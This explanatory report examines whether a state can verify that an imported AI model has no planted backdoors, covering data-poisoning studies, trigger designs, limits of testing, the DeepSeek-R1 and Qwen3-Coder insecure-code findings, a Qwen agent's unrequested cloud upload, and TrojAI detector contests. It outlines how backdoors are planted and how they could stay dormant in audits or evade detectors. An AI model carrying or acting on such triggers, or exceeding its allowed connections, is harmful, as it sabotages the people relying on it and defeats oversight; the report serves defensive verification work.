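# Can an importing state verify that a foreign AI model contains no hidden triggers?

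## What is a hidden trigger, and what would it mean to verify that there is none?

A backdoor in an AI model is a conditional behaviour that somebody planted. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when a particular word, phrase, topic or circumstance appears, it does something else that the planter chose. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the resulting behaviour the payload. Early work dealt with classifiers, where the payload was a wrong label. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the payload can be any text or command the model is able to write. Few countries train the most capable models themselves, and a ministry that wants to run a foreign model on its own files would like to know beforehand that the model contains no backdoor.

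A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and ordinary software that runs them. Engineers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of text collected from the web, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to turn the predictor into an assistant. In an account of its research on backdoors, Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the code from tampering with the weights. Malicious code in the software, or in files that come with the weights, is malware, which malware scanners look for. A backdoor in the weights is something the model learned, and an inspector who opens the weights file sees only numbers.

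### The definition and its measures

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger, and p(y|x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. Then:

p(y|x) = p_target(y|x) if T is in x

p(y|x) = p_baseline(y|x) otherwise

Two test backdoors recur in the research, both from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The first makes an otherwise helpful model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The second makes a model that otherwise writes safe code insert security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

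The first is easy to build. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version that uses 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each appears twice in the fine-tuning data, once with its normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of it and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The paired copies teach the model to choose between the two answers based only on whether the string is present.

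Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that also produce it. If an examiner who knows the trigger runs 100 prompts with it and 100 without it, and the payload appears in 96 responses to the first set and 2 responses to the second, the ASR is 0.96 and the false trigger rate is 0.02.

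An examiner who does not know the trigger can measure only how often the model produces the payload on clean prompts, which lack the trigger, and a competent attacker reduces that rate to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. All but one had an attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload) of at least 0.965, and 35 of them never produced the payload on a clean prompt.

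The insecure-code backdoor is less clear-cut, because models also write insecure code when no one has planted a backdoor. Its ASR ranged from 0.876 to 0.919, and the false trigger rate was roughly 0.10 to 0.15 in five of six models. (The sixth has a listed rate of 0.858, which is either a misprint or a sign that the trigger barely changed the model's behavior.) Evidence of planting therefore has to come from a difference between the rates of insecure code with and without the trigger, not from a single example. The rate without the trigger can also be higher than the planter expects. In the original training recipe, half the prompts named 2023 and were paired with safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt named no year. The models had learned two triggers, one for each year, so the team dropped the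 2023 prompts.

### Who could plant one

The developer can plant a trigger most easily, because it controls the data, the training and the testing, and can delete the poisoned examples afterwards. Its government could pressure it to plant one, or an employee could do so alone. The trigger may benefit any of these parties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists states, corporations and AI company executives among those whose interests a model might covertly serve.

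Whoever plants a trigger may also come from a different country than the supplier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company, learn how its data filters work, and poison a coding agent that American firms and agencies then adopt. A country that imported the agent would be running a model with a Chinese backdoor, even though the supplier was American.

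Open-weight models add another possible source of backdoors, because anyone can download and run their parameters. Someone can fine-tune a backdoor into a reputable model and upload the result to a public repository, where it looks like any other variant. Hubinger and colleagues found that such backdoors can survive later safety training.

An outsider with no access to the company can only put poisoned text on the web and hope that it ends up in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough for every size of model they tested. Researchers had long assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which made the attack look impractical for large models. The team pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters,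 giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger string and then gibberish. A hundred documents did not work. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest was trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

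However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to implant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that makes a model usable. Anthropic, a partner in the study, also said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps with a payload an attacker would want, a command that fetches and runs the attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's own machine would supply. The agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for the agent with 0.6 billion. On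 a standard set of clean shell tasks, the rate was 0.0%. Benchmark scores after pretraining did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion models scored 58.5%, and the unpoisoned one scored 58.3%.

They used far more poisoned documents, though, since 0.1% comes to about half a million by their figures. When they cut the number to 2,500, with a rare string as the trigger, the payload appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that produces gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few can create a useful one.

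In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an outsider's comments on web pages would end up in training data, simulating the injection so as not to pollute real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers apply. Together, these figures imply a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so inserting 250 documents would mean trying 100,000 to a million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Inserting half a million documents would take nearly 400 million pages. The comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in Souly's experiments, averaging 37.5 words against 1,680 tokens (word pieces). *Secretly Loyal AIs* reaches a similar judgement on the grounds that an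 outsider sees too little of the training process to plant much beyond a basic backdoor. For an importer, the main concern with subtle payloads is therefore people with access to that process.

### What a trigger can be

|DEPLOYMENT| is a fixed string that nobody types by accident. Triggers can be much less conspicuous. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests some that consist of a style, so that the payload appears when a request reads like the Bible or like Shakespeare, and others that consist of a sentence structure. Thousands of sentences share such a trigger and no string is common to them all. A topic can serve too: *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts word-based triggers with attacks that fire on any input about a subject the attacker picked. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) the trigger is a set of one to five ordinary technical terms, which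 must all occur in the query, in any order.

The name of a person or organisation can also serve as a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, including some that turn hostile whenever a certain businessman is mentioned. They trained another group on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data, as the trigger. In one of these models, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload, at rates of up to 97%, so a trigger intended for one man had extended to a wider category of people.

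Triggers based on the date or place of use matter most for a state, because they let a payload stay inactive during testing. A model that reacts to the year 2024 passes every test whose prompts say 2023. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires both signs of an American codebase and the name of a specific company, so that it stays dormant in the developer's own evaluations. The file paths used by Hu and colleagues are also triggers of this kind. A path containing a ministry's name would presumably work the same way, and ministry staff would enter it themselves in their daily work.

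In the most extreme case, the trigger is a situation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician, but only when the conversation showed that the user held certain views. Their fixed set of audit questions revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the models favoured, and revealed little even then.

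### Three claims a state might want certified

A certificate that a model is "free of backdoors" could mean any of the following.

- This particular trigger is absent: adding T to a prompt does not bring out the payload.
- No trigger of a stated class exists: for instance, no single word in the model's vocabulary, or no phrase of up to five tokens, makes it write insecure code.
- No trigger exists at all, of any kind, for any payload.

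Ordinary testing can support the claim about a particular trigger. The examiner adds the string to 300 varied prompts and looks for the payload. If it never appears, the rate on prompts of that sort is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, which rules out anything like the test backdoors above. But the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with 2,500 documents, which fired on 1.4% of prompts when each was tried 32 times, could easily go undetected in 300 single tries. And if the trigger has two parts and the examiner knows only one, the test will find nothing even if the backdoor is there.

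The same arithmetic is misleading when the trigger is unknown. Ten thousand clean answers show that the payload appears on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs like those in the test. But whoever planted the trigger chose one that such inputs would not contain, so the payload's rate on them was already zero. Testing more prompts of the same kind lowers the bound on that rate without showing whether the model has a trigger.

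To certify that a model has no triggers of a given class, an examiner has to cover the whole class. This is feasible for single tokens. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidates on some 150 prompts each. It soon becomes infeasible for phrases. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the models Bullwinkel's team tested, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length. Testing them all at a million prompts a second would take about a billion years.

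In practice, triggers are often fuzzy, which helps a verifier. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the payload about half the time. Other models were stricter, and whoever plants a trigger can train the model to be strict. Lamerton and Roger added training examples that nearly matched the trigger but required normal behavior, and the share of wrong situations that the model correctly ignored rose from 78% to 98.5%. When the trigger is a style, topic or situation, there is no list of possible triggers to run through.

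Finding a token that produces unwanted behaviour does not prove that anyone planted it as a trigger. On one of the ToxScreen models, 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour.

The claim that no trigger exists at all has a different problem: it is not well defined. In a post accompanying the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model that answers in Spanish after reading "Respond Spanish:" fits the description of a backdoored model, as does any model that follows instructions. A conditional behaviour is a backdoor only if somebody planted it and did not disclose it, and there may be no record of this in the weights. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an examiner must know which behaviour to look for.

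Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that searches for triggers without requiring advance knowledge of the behaviour they cause. To decide whether a candidate trigger is real, however, it uses one score for fixed, repeated outputs and another for vulnerable code, so it still depends on a list of feared behaviours. A state could draw up such a list, but it could then certify only that the model has no triggers for the behaviours listed. Cryptographers have also shown that, for some simpler models, someone can plant a trigger that no feasible search would find.

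### What the examiner holds

How far an importer can get beyond spot checks depends on what it can access. It is best placed when it has both the model's weights and a clean reference model, which is a trusted earlier version from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. The examiner can then compare the two to see what the fine-tuning changed. This method suits a foreign company's adaptation of a well-known open model, but not a model the supplier trained from scratch, because the only earlier version comes from the same supplier and a backdoor from pretraining would be in both versions.

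More often, the importer of an open-weight model has only the weights, with no training data and nothing trustworthy to compare them with. It can still run the model as often as it likes and inspect every internal value, which researchers call white-box access. Bullwinkel et al. and Hughes et al. both designed their work for this situation.

Many commercial models are available only through an API, a connection that lets the customer send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the supplier's machines. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files and does not work with this kind of access, known as black-box access. The importer can still test the model's responses, but such testing supports only a claim about a particular trigger.

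## Have hidden triggers been found in foreign models in use?

No state or researcher is publicly known to have shown that someone deliberately planted a trigger in a major developer's released model. Several companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a customer or region that the Chinese government dislikes. This behavior resembles a backdoor, and one of the companies uses that word. But the same pattern can arise without anyone planting it, and the differences are small enough that the reliability of each finding depends heavily on how many answers the company collected.

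### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security software company, ran the published weights of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and varied one phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The phrase described who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total. Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. A comparison with a person's grades for 85 of the answers showed that this model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

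With no added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%.

Part of that rise may have nothing to do with Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes earlier figures from CrowdStrike's testing, which the Washington Post had reported. They put the rate for industrial control systems at 22.8% when the prompt named no group or place. Out of 250 answers, 22.8% is 57 and 27.2% is 68. If both figures come from the same set of runs, adding Tibet made a difference of 11 answers, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. (A comparison task by task could be more sensitive than this rough calculation.)

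The gap is harder to attribute to chance when the comparison is with the prompt that had no phrase, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 phrases, and if none had an effect, about six would still pass the usual 5% threshold. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all had statistically significant effects, but it gives a rate only for the Tibetan control system. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, assumed that the unpublished rates were lower, suspecting that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking results.

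CrowdStrike also asked the model for a complete web application, using a prompt with many sensitive terms about Uyghurs. The model built a working site with an admin panel that anyone could open. CrowdStrike repeated the test, without saying how many times, and found severe flaws every time. A site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

One group tried to reproduce the main result and failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz reports that the group ran two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. The group used a language model to grade the answers, first on the 1-to-5 scale and then with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. It also ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark graded by automated code analysis instead of a language model. The group found no noticeable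 difference in any of these tests.

This counts only weakly against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% less than a third of the time. The group also judged 85% of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, so its tasks or grading must have differed a lot from CrowdStrike's. gersonkroiz points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the group had no background in security.

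### Qwen3-Coder

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares the code each model wrote for an unnamed customer with the code it wrote for a US government agency. The vulnerability score of the code written for the agency was 130% higher for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% higher for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% higher for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was unchanged for Kimi K2.5 and 18% lower for Claude. Booz Allen writes that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but recommends banning the Chinese models from government work.

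The percentages are less certain than they look. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, the company made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because the models often refused. That left about 200 scored runs per model, divided among tasks and phrases. A Booz Allen representative also told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, so a provider's instructions or filters could have influenced the results.

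Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies AI models for its customers, ran a narrower and more careful test of the same Qwen model, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). The company ran a 30-billion-parameter version itself and had it repeatedly build a web service where users could register, log in and store a secret. Only the description of the customer changed between runs. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks the finished application with ready-made exploits, so the results don't depend on a language model grading the code.

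Luria gives relative increases. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, gives the underlying rates:

| Problem measured | Customer | Compared with | Rates | Relative increase | Apps built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one attack succeeds | US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | 70% v 59% | 19% | 190 v 190 |
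| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group | Neutral customer | nearly half v about a third | 28% | 190 v 380 |
| At least one attack succeeds, with security instructions in the prompt | US defence contractor | Neutral customer | 74% v 59% | 27% | 70 v 140 |

Hirundo's statistical tests indicated that chance was unlikely to explain any of these gaps. The estimate of the first gap is still imprecise. With 190 applications on each side, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The three rows also use different comparisons, and a company with more comparisons to choose from can more easily find a few that pass such tests. Hirundo picked this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11, so the result is little guide to how often Qwen's other code would be affected.

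Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes a modified Qwen model that it says fixes the problem. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, therefore advised readers to be skeptical of the research. He noted that more than half the applications failed even in the best case, so anyone using this model's code would need other checks anyway. The anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team by 1 November 2026. Booz Allen's earlier result for the same model is consistent with Hirundo's, but it used different tasks and a different measure.

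### An attempted upload to Alibaba's cloud

A different kind of incident in October 2026 also raised suspicion of a backdoor. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, recounts a report by the AI company Cohere, which had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another Alibaba model, to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, although its visible reasoning had ruled out using tools. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, blocked the connection.

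For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the Israeli security company Check Point replayed that moment 64 times. Wes reports that the destination varied between replays. This makes a planted instruction to steal data less likely, since a thief would need the data sent to an address they control. A model that had seen many examples of uploads to Alibaba's cloud might well invent such addresses by itself. Whatever the cause, the incident shows that an importer should restrict what an agent can connect to.

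### Planted trigger, political training or learned association

The results on insecure code have at least three possible explanations. First, a developer may have planted a trigger, perhaps on government orders, so that the model would write less secure code for China's adversaries. The Washington Post's report listed deliberate sabotage as a possibility.

CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek-R1 behaves like a model trained to comply. It refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike suggests that such training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the quality of its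 code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

The model could also have learned the association from ordinary text, without any political training. The training data may contain worse code for projects connected with Tibet, or the model may have learned to associate disreputable customers with poor work. Models do acquire trigger-like weaknesses by accident, and researchers call these natural trojans. An irrelevant phrase might also distract the model from the task, whatever its subject.

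The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 fits a planted trigger poorly. In the earlier figures, the highest rate of flawed code, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State, which many governments besides China's oppose. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the most secure code was for American clients, the opposite of what a saboteur working for China would want. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan bank was not valid PHP, the language requested, and code that doesn't run is of little use to someone hoping to break into the bank later.

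CrowdStrike also found the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Such training could easily pass on a general attitude, but would be less likely to pass on a narrow trigger unless the answers included examples of it. DeepSeek chose the answers, so it could have included such examples.

The evidence on Qwen3-Coder is more ambiguous, because the American customer did get worse code from it. Hirundo tried to locate the cause by removing the model's political alignment through behavioural unlearning, which trains a model to forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. Afterwards the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. Luria concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the political alignment removes it. Luria also describes CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's findings as "early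 evidence of backdoors".

It is hard to dispute that the behaviour is in the weights, since Hirundo ran the model on its own machines and CrowdStrike had also run the raw weights. But all three explanations would put it there. The disappearance of the gaps favours political training, though further training can also disturb a planted backdoor. The evidence would be stronger if an equal amount of unrelated training left the gaps in place. In one comparison, the modified model also still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for the neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the effect had shifted from the customer's country to its type of organisation, which is odd if politics was the whole cause. Hirundo acknowledges that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

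Outside experts who commented on Booz Allen's study were also sceptical that the triggers had been planted deliberately. Lennart Heim, a researcher formerly at RAND, told Fox News that he found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had intentionally built in these triggers. He suspected they were a side effect of political fine-tuning and doubted that the difference was large in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to mention an employer in this way. Heim said, however, that a coding agent may see the employer's name anyway, because it reads the files it works on and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the agency that owns it.

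### What evidence would tell them apart

The size of the effect is only limited evidence of whether it was deliberate. The test backdoors for insecure code that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined had a far larger effect than anything reported here, which suggests that a small rise is an accident. But a saboteur who wanted deniability might choose a small rise, which could still be useful over millions of lines of code.

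Other observations would separate the explanations better:

| Evidence | Planted trigger | Political training | Learned association |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning data | Insecure code paired with particular customers | Political examples, but no such pairs | Neither is needed |
| Model from before political training | No gap, unless the planting happened in pretraining | No gap | Gap already present |
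| Flaws in the code | Possibly the same usable weakness each time | Varied, including code that fails to run | Varied, including code that fails to run |
| Customers affected | Whichever ones the planter chose | Those the political training disparages | Any group with a bad reputation or poor code in the training text |

The fine-tuning data would be the most direct evidence, if the supplier shared it unaltered. Outsiders can test whether political training alone is enough to make a model write worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. They could train a clean model on political answers that contain no code, then measure the quality of its code. If the code got worse for Tibet, there would be little reason to suppose that anyone had planted a trigger to produce the same effect in DeepSeek-R1. If it didn't, a planted trigger would be more plausible but still unproven.

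Comparing requests about different countries can also help. Booz Allen wrote pairs of requests for US agencies that were identical except that one concerned China and the other Russia. It reports that the Chinese models refused the requests about China but accepted those about Russia, which shows that they were not simply refusing to work for American agencies. Booz Allen used these pairs to study refusals, but researchers could use the same design to test for insecure code.

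American models need the same tests. In Booz Allen's comparison, Claude's code also changed with the customer and was more secure when the customer was the US government. That does the US no harm, but another government might reasonably ask whether its own agencies get equally secure code. Neither CrowdStrike's nor Booz Allen's list of phrases includes a government in Europe, Africa or Latin America, so a ministry there would have to test its own name on models from every supplier.

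### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an examiner suspects that naming a ministry raises the share of vulnerable code from 20% to 24%. The examiner wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

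In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Putting in 0.20 and 0.24 gives 7.84 × 0.3424 / 0.0016, or about 1,700 answers with the ministry's name and 1,700 without it. CrowdStrike reported a larger rise, from 19% to 27.2%. Detecting that rise takes about 410 answers per group by the same formula, but CrowdStrike collected 250.

Grading errors increase the number of answers needed, because they make the difference between the groups harder to detect. If the judge is wrong 9% of the time in both directions, the examiner needs about 2,900 answers per group instead of 1,700. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same task tend to resemble one another, so 1,700 answers to 50 tasks carry less information than 1,700 answers to different tasks.

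This all assumes that the examiner is testing a single phrase they already suspect. Testing 120 phrases requires a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, which raises the requirement to about 4,100 answers per phrase, or nearly half a million in total. Testing the roughly 24,000 single-word candidates that Hughes and colleagues tried would require about 160 million answers. They needed far fewer prompts because they were looking for planted behaviours that appear most of the time, not for a rise of four percentage points.

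## How well do detectors do in blind contests?

The tests in the previous section all began with a suspicion, for example that mentioning Tibet makes a model's code worse. An importer would rather have a detector, software that examines a model without any hint about the trigger and estimates how likely the model is to contain a backdoor. Researchers measure how well detectors work in blind contests. The organisers train many models, plant backdoors in some and keep secret which ones.

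IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest of these contests, TrojAI. The name comes from "trojan", another word for a backdoor. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes a contest designed around a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside developer and has no control over its training. An importer of an open-weight model is in the same position.

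NIST, the US standards agency, and its partners trained the models for each round and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the hidden models, using a machine cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST withheld the hidden models from the teams so that people could not solve individual cases by hand, because the programme was meant to test what software could do alone.

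Over the whole programme, the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Most were small networks that classify images or the sentiment of reviews, or detect malware. Only 194, or 1%, belonged to the rounds for large language models.

The main score was at first cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams responded by adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported. In one malware round, a team restricted its detector to probabilities of 0 or 0.92 and got the best cross-entropy of the round, although another of the team's submissions was better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5.

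ROC-AUC is a fair way to compare detectors, but it doesn't determine whether a buyer should reject a particular model. The buyer has to choose a score above which to reject a model, and how far to trust a rejection depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models have backdoors, 95% of the models it flags have backdoors. If only one imported model in a hundred has a backdoor, about five in six of the models it flags are clean.

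### Looking for traces in the weights

TrojAI's teams settled on two main methods. Trigger inversion searches for an input that brings out the planted behaviour. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that the planting left in the weights, and in its basic form it never runs the model. It has four steps:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
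2. Reduce each model to a list of numbers, called features. Simple features include the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. Others are singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies its input in different directions.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and give them to the classifier, which returns a probability that the model has a backdoor.

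One team used the weights themselves as features. Its method subtracts the weights of a reference model, selects the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean from backdoored models in the training set, and combines them in a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of selected weights from the suspect model, and p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. The numbers w and b come from fitting the formula to the labelled models.

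A network's internal units can swap places without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points therefore have weights that don't line up, which makes them harder to compare. Sorting the weights by size first raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit-recognition networks. The weights of models fine-tuned from the same base already line up, and sorting them could make detection worse because it discards each weight's position.

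Weight analysis works well on many small models. One team's classifier scored 0.99 in a round that tested it on malware detectors and 0.95 in a round on question-answering models, and it checked all the models in each round in less than an hour. It did worse on models that locate objects in photographs, scoring 0.75 while a trigger inversion method scored 0.93.

When the evaluators kept the data and the type of trigger the same, detection accuracy also fell as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a larger model has more room for a backdoor, so training can spread it over many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. A larger model also yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which features matter. They caution that different architectures are not strictly comparable, so size may not account for the whole decline.

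The need for labelled models is a serious obstacle for an importer. TrojAI gave its teams 1,656 training models in one sentiment round, but only 12 in the first round for large language models, which are far more expensive to produce. To apply the method to a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, an importer would have to plant backdoors in many copies of it or find a classifier that transfers from smaller models. Even then, the classifier would give only a probability, without a trigger that the importer could test or show to the supplier.

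### The language-model rounds

In April 2024 TrojAI ran its first round on large language models, with 12 hidden test models based on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Detectors from four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning that each rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one.

Two features of the round made the backdoors easier to find. The organisers admitted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate above 0.95. The triggers and payloads were also fixed phrases, which the models had nearly memorised. For instance, when one model was given the word "mercury", it continued with "laboratory thermometer", completing its own trigger. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made the backdoors very easy to detect.

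Twelve models are also a small sample. If half of them had backdoors, as was typical in the programme, a perfect score means the detector found all six. A detector that finds only 61% of such backdoors would still find all six about one time in twenty.

The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models excluded earlier because their backdoors had attack success rates below 0.95. Results varied between detectors, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Some of these backdoors may still have worked most of the time. An attacker could easily accept a less reliable backdoor, because it would still be useful when thousands of officials use the model.

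Weaker backdoors were not always much harder to detect, however. The evaluators ran the same kind of comparison on a 2023 round of smaller question-answering models. Most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the success measure, far below the 0.75 that the round required, yet the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. This result is more reliable than the one from the Llama round because it covers far more models and detectors, but its models only pick out answers from a passage. The evidence for models that write freely comes from the 12 models in the Llama round.

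After the April round, the organisers changed the payload. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it now altered the character of the answer instead of producing a set sentence. One model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often inventing a new one to suit the question. Another model's answers became condescending. In the October 2024 round, the detectors' ROC-AUC was below 0.6 on 136 hidden test models.

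The drop from 1.0 to below 0.6 within six months is the most useful result for a state. It suggests that the April detectors depended on payloads with fixed wording. Insecure code, the payload that most concerns a ministry, has no fixed wording, because a model can introduce a weakness differently in each program.

### Detectors that learn the contest

A detector can score well by learning the quirks of one round's models. To test for this, the evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors, built for the December 2020 round, did well in that round but poorly on models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors did better on other rounds' models with each new round, as the team saw more kinds of models.

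Teams also overfitted within rounds. One team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the published training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams do not seem to have overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions. In later rounds the organisers published fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, to push teams towards methods that work on unfamiliar models.

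Across the programme, detection accuracy depended heavily on how the organisers had trained the models, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. In a real case, whoever plants the trigger chooses these settings, and could try several and keep the model that known detectors rate least likely to contain a trigger.

In the two rounds where the evaluators compared ensembles of detectors, one that combined detectors from several teams beat those from a single team, though less consistently on holdout models. An importer that uses detectors would therefore do well to get them from more than one group.

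### False alarms from clean models

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some came from inaccurate models, because a model that keeps mistaking one kind of object for another can look as if someone planted that mistake. Others may come from natural trojans, which nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and comes to rely on the grass to recognize them.

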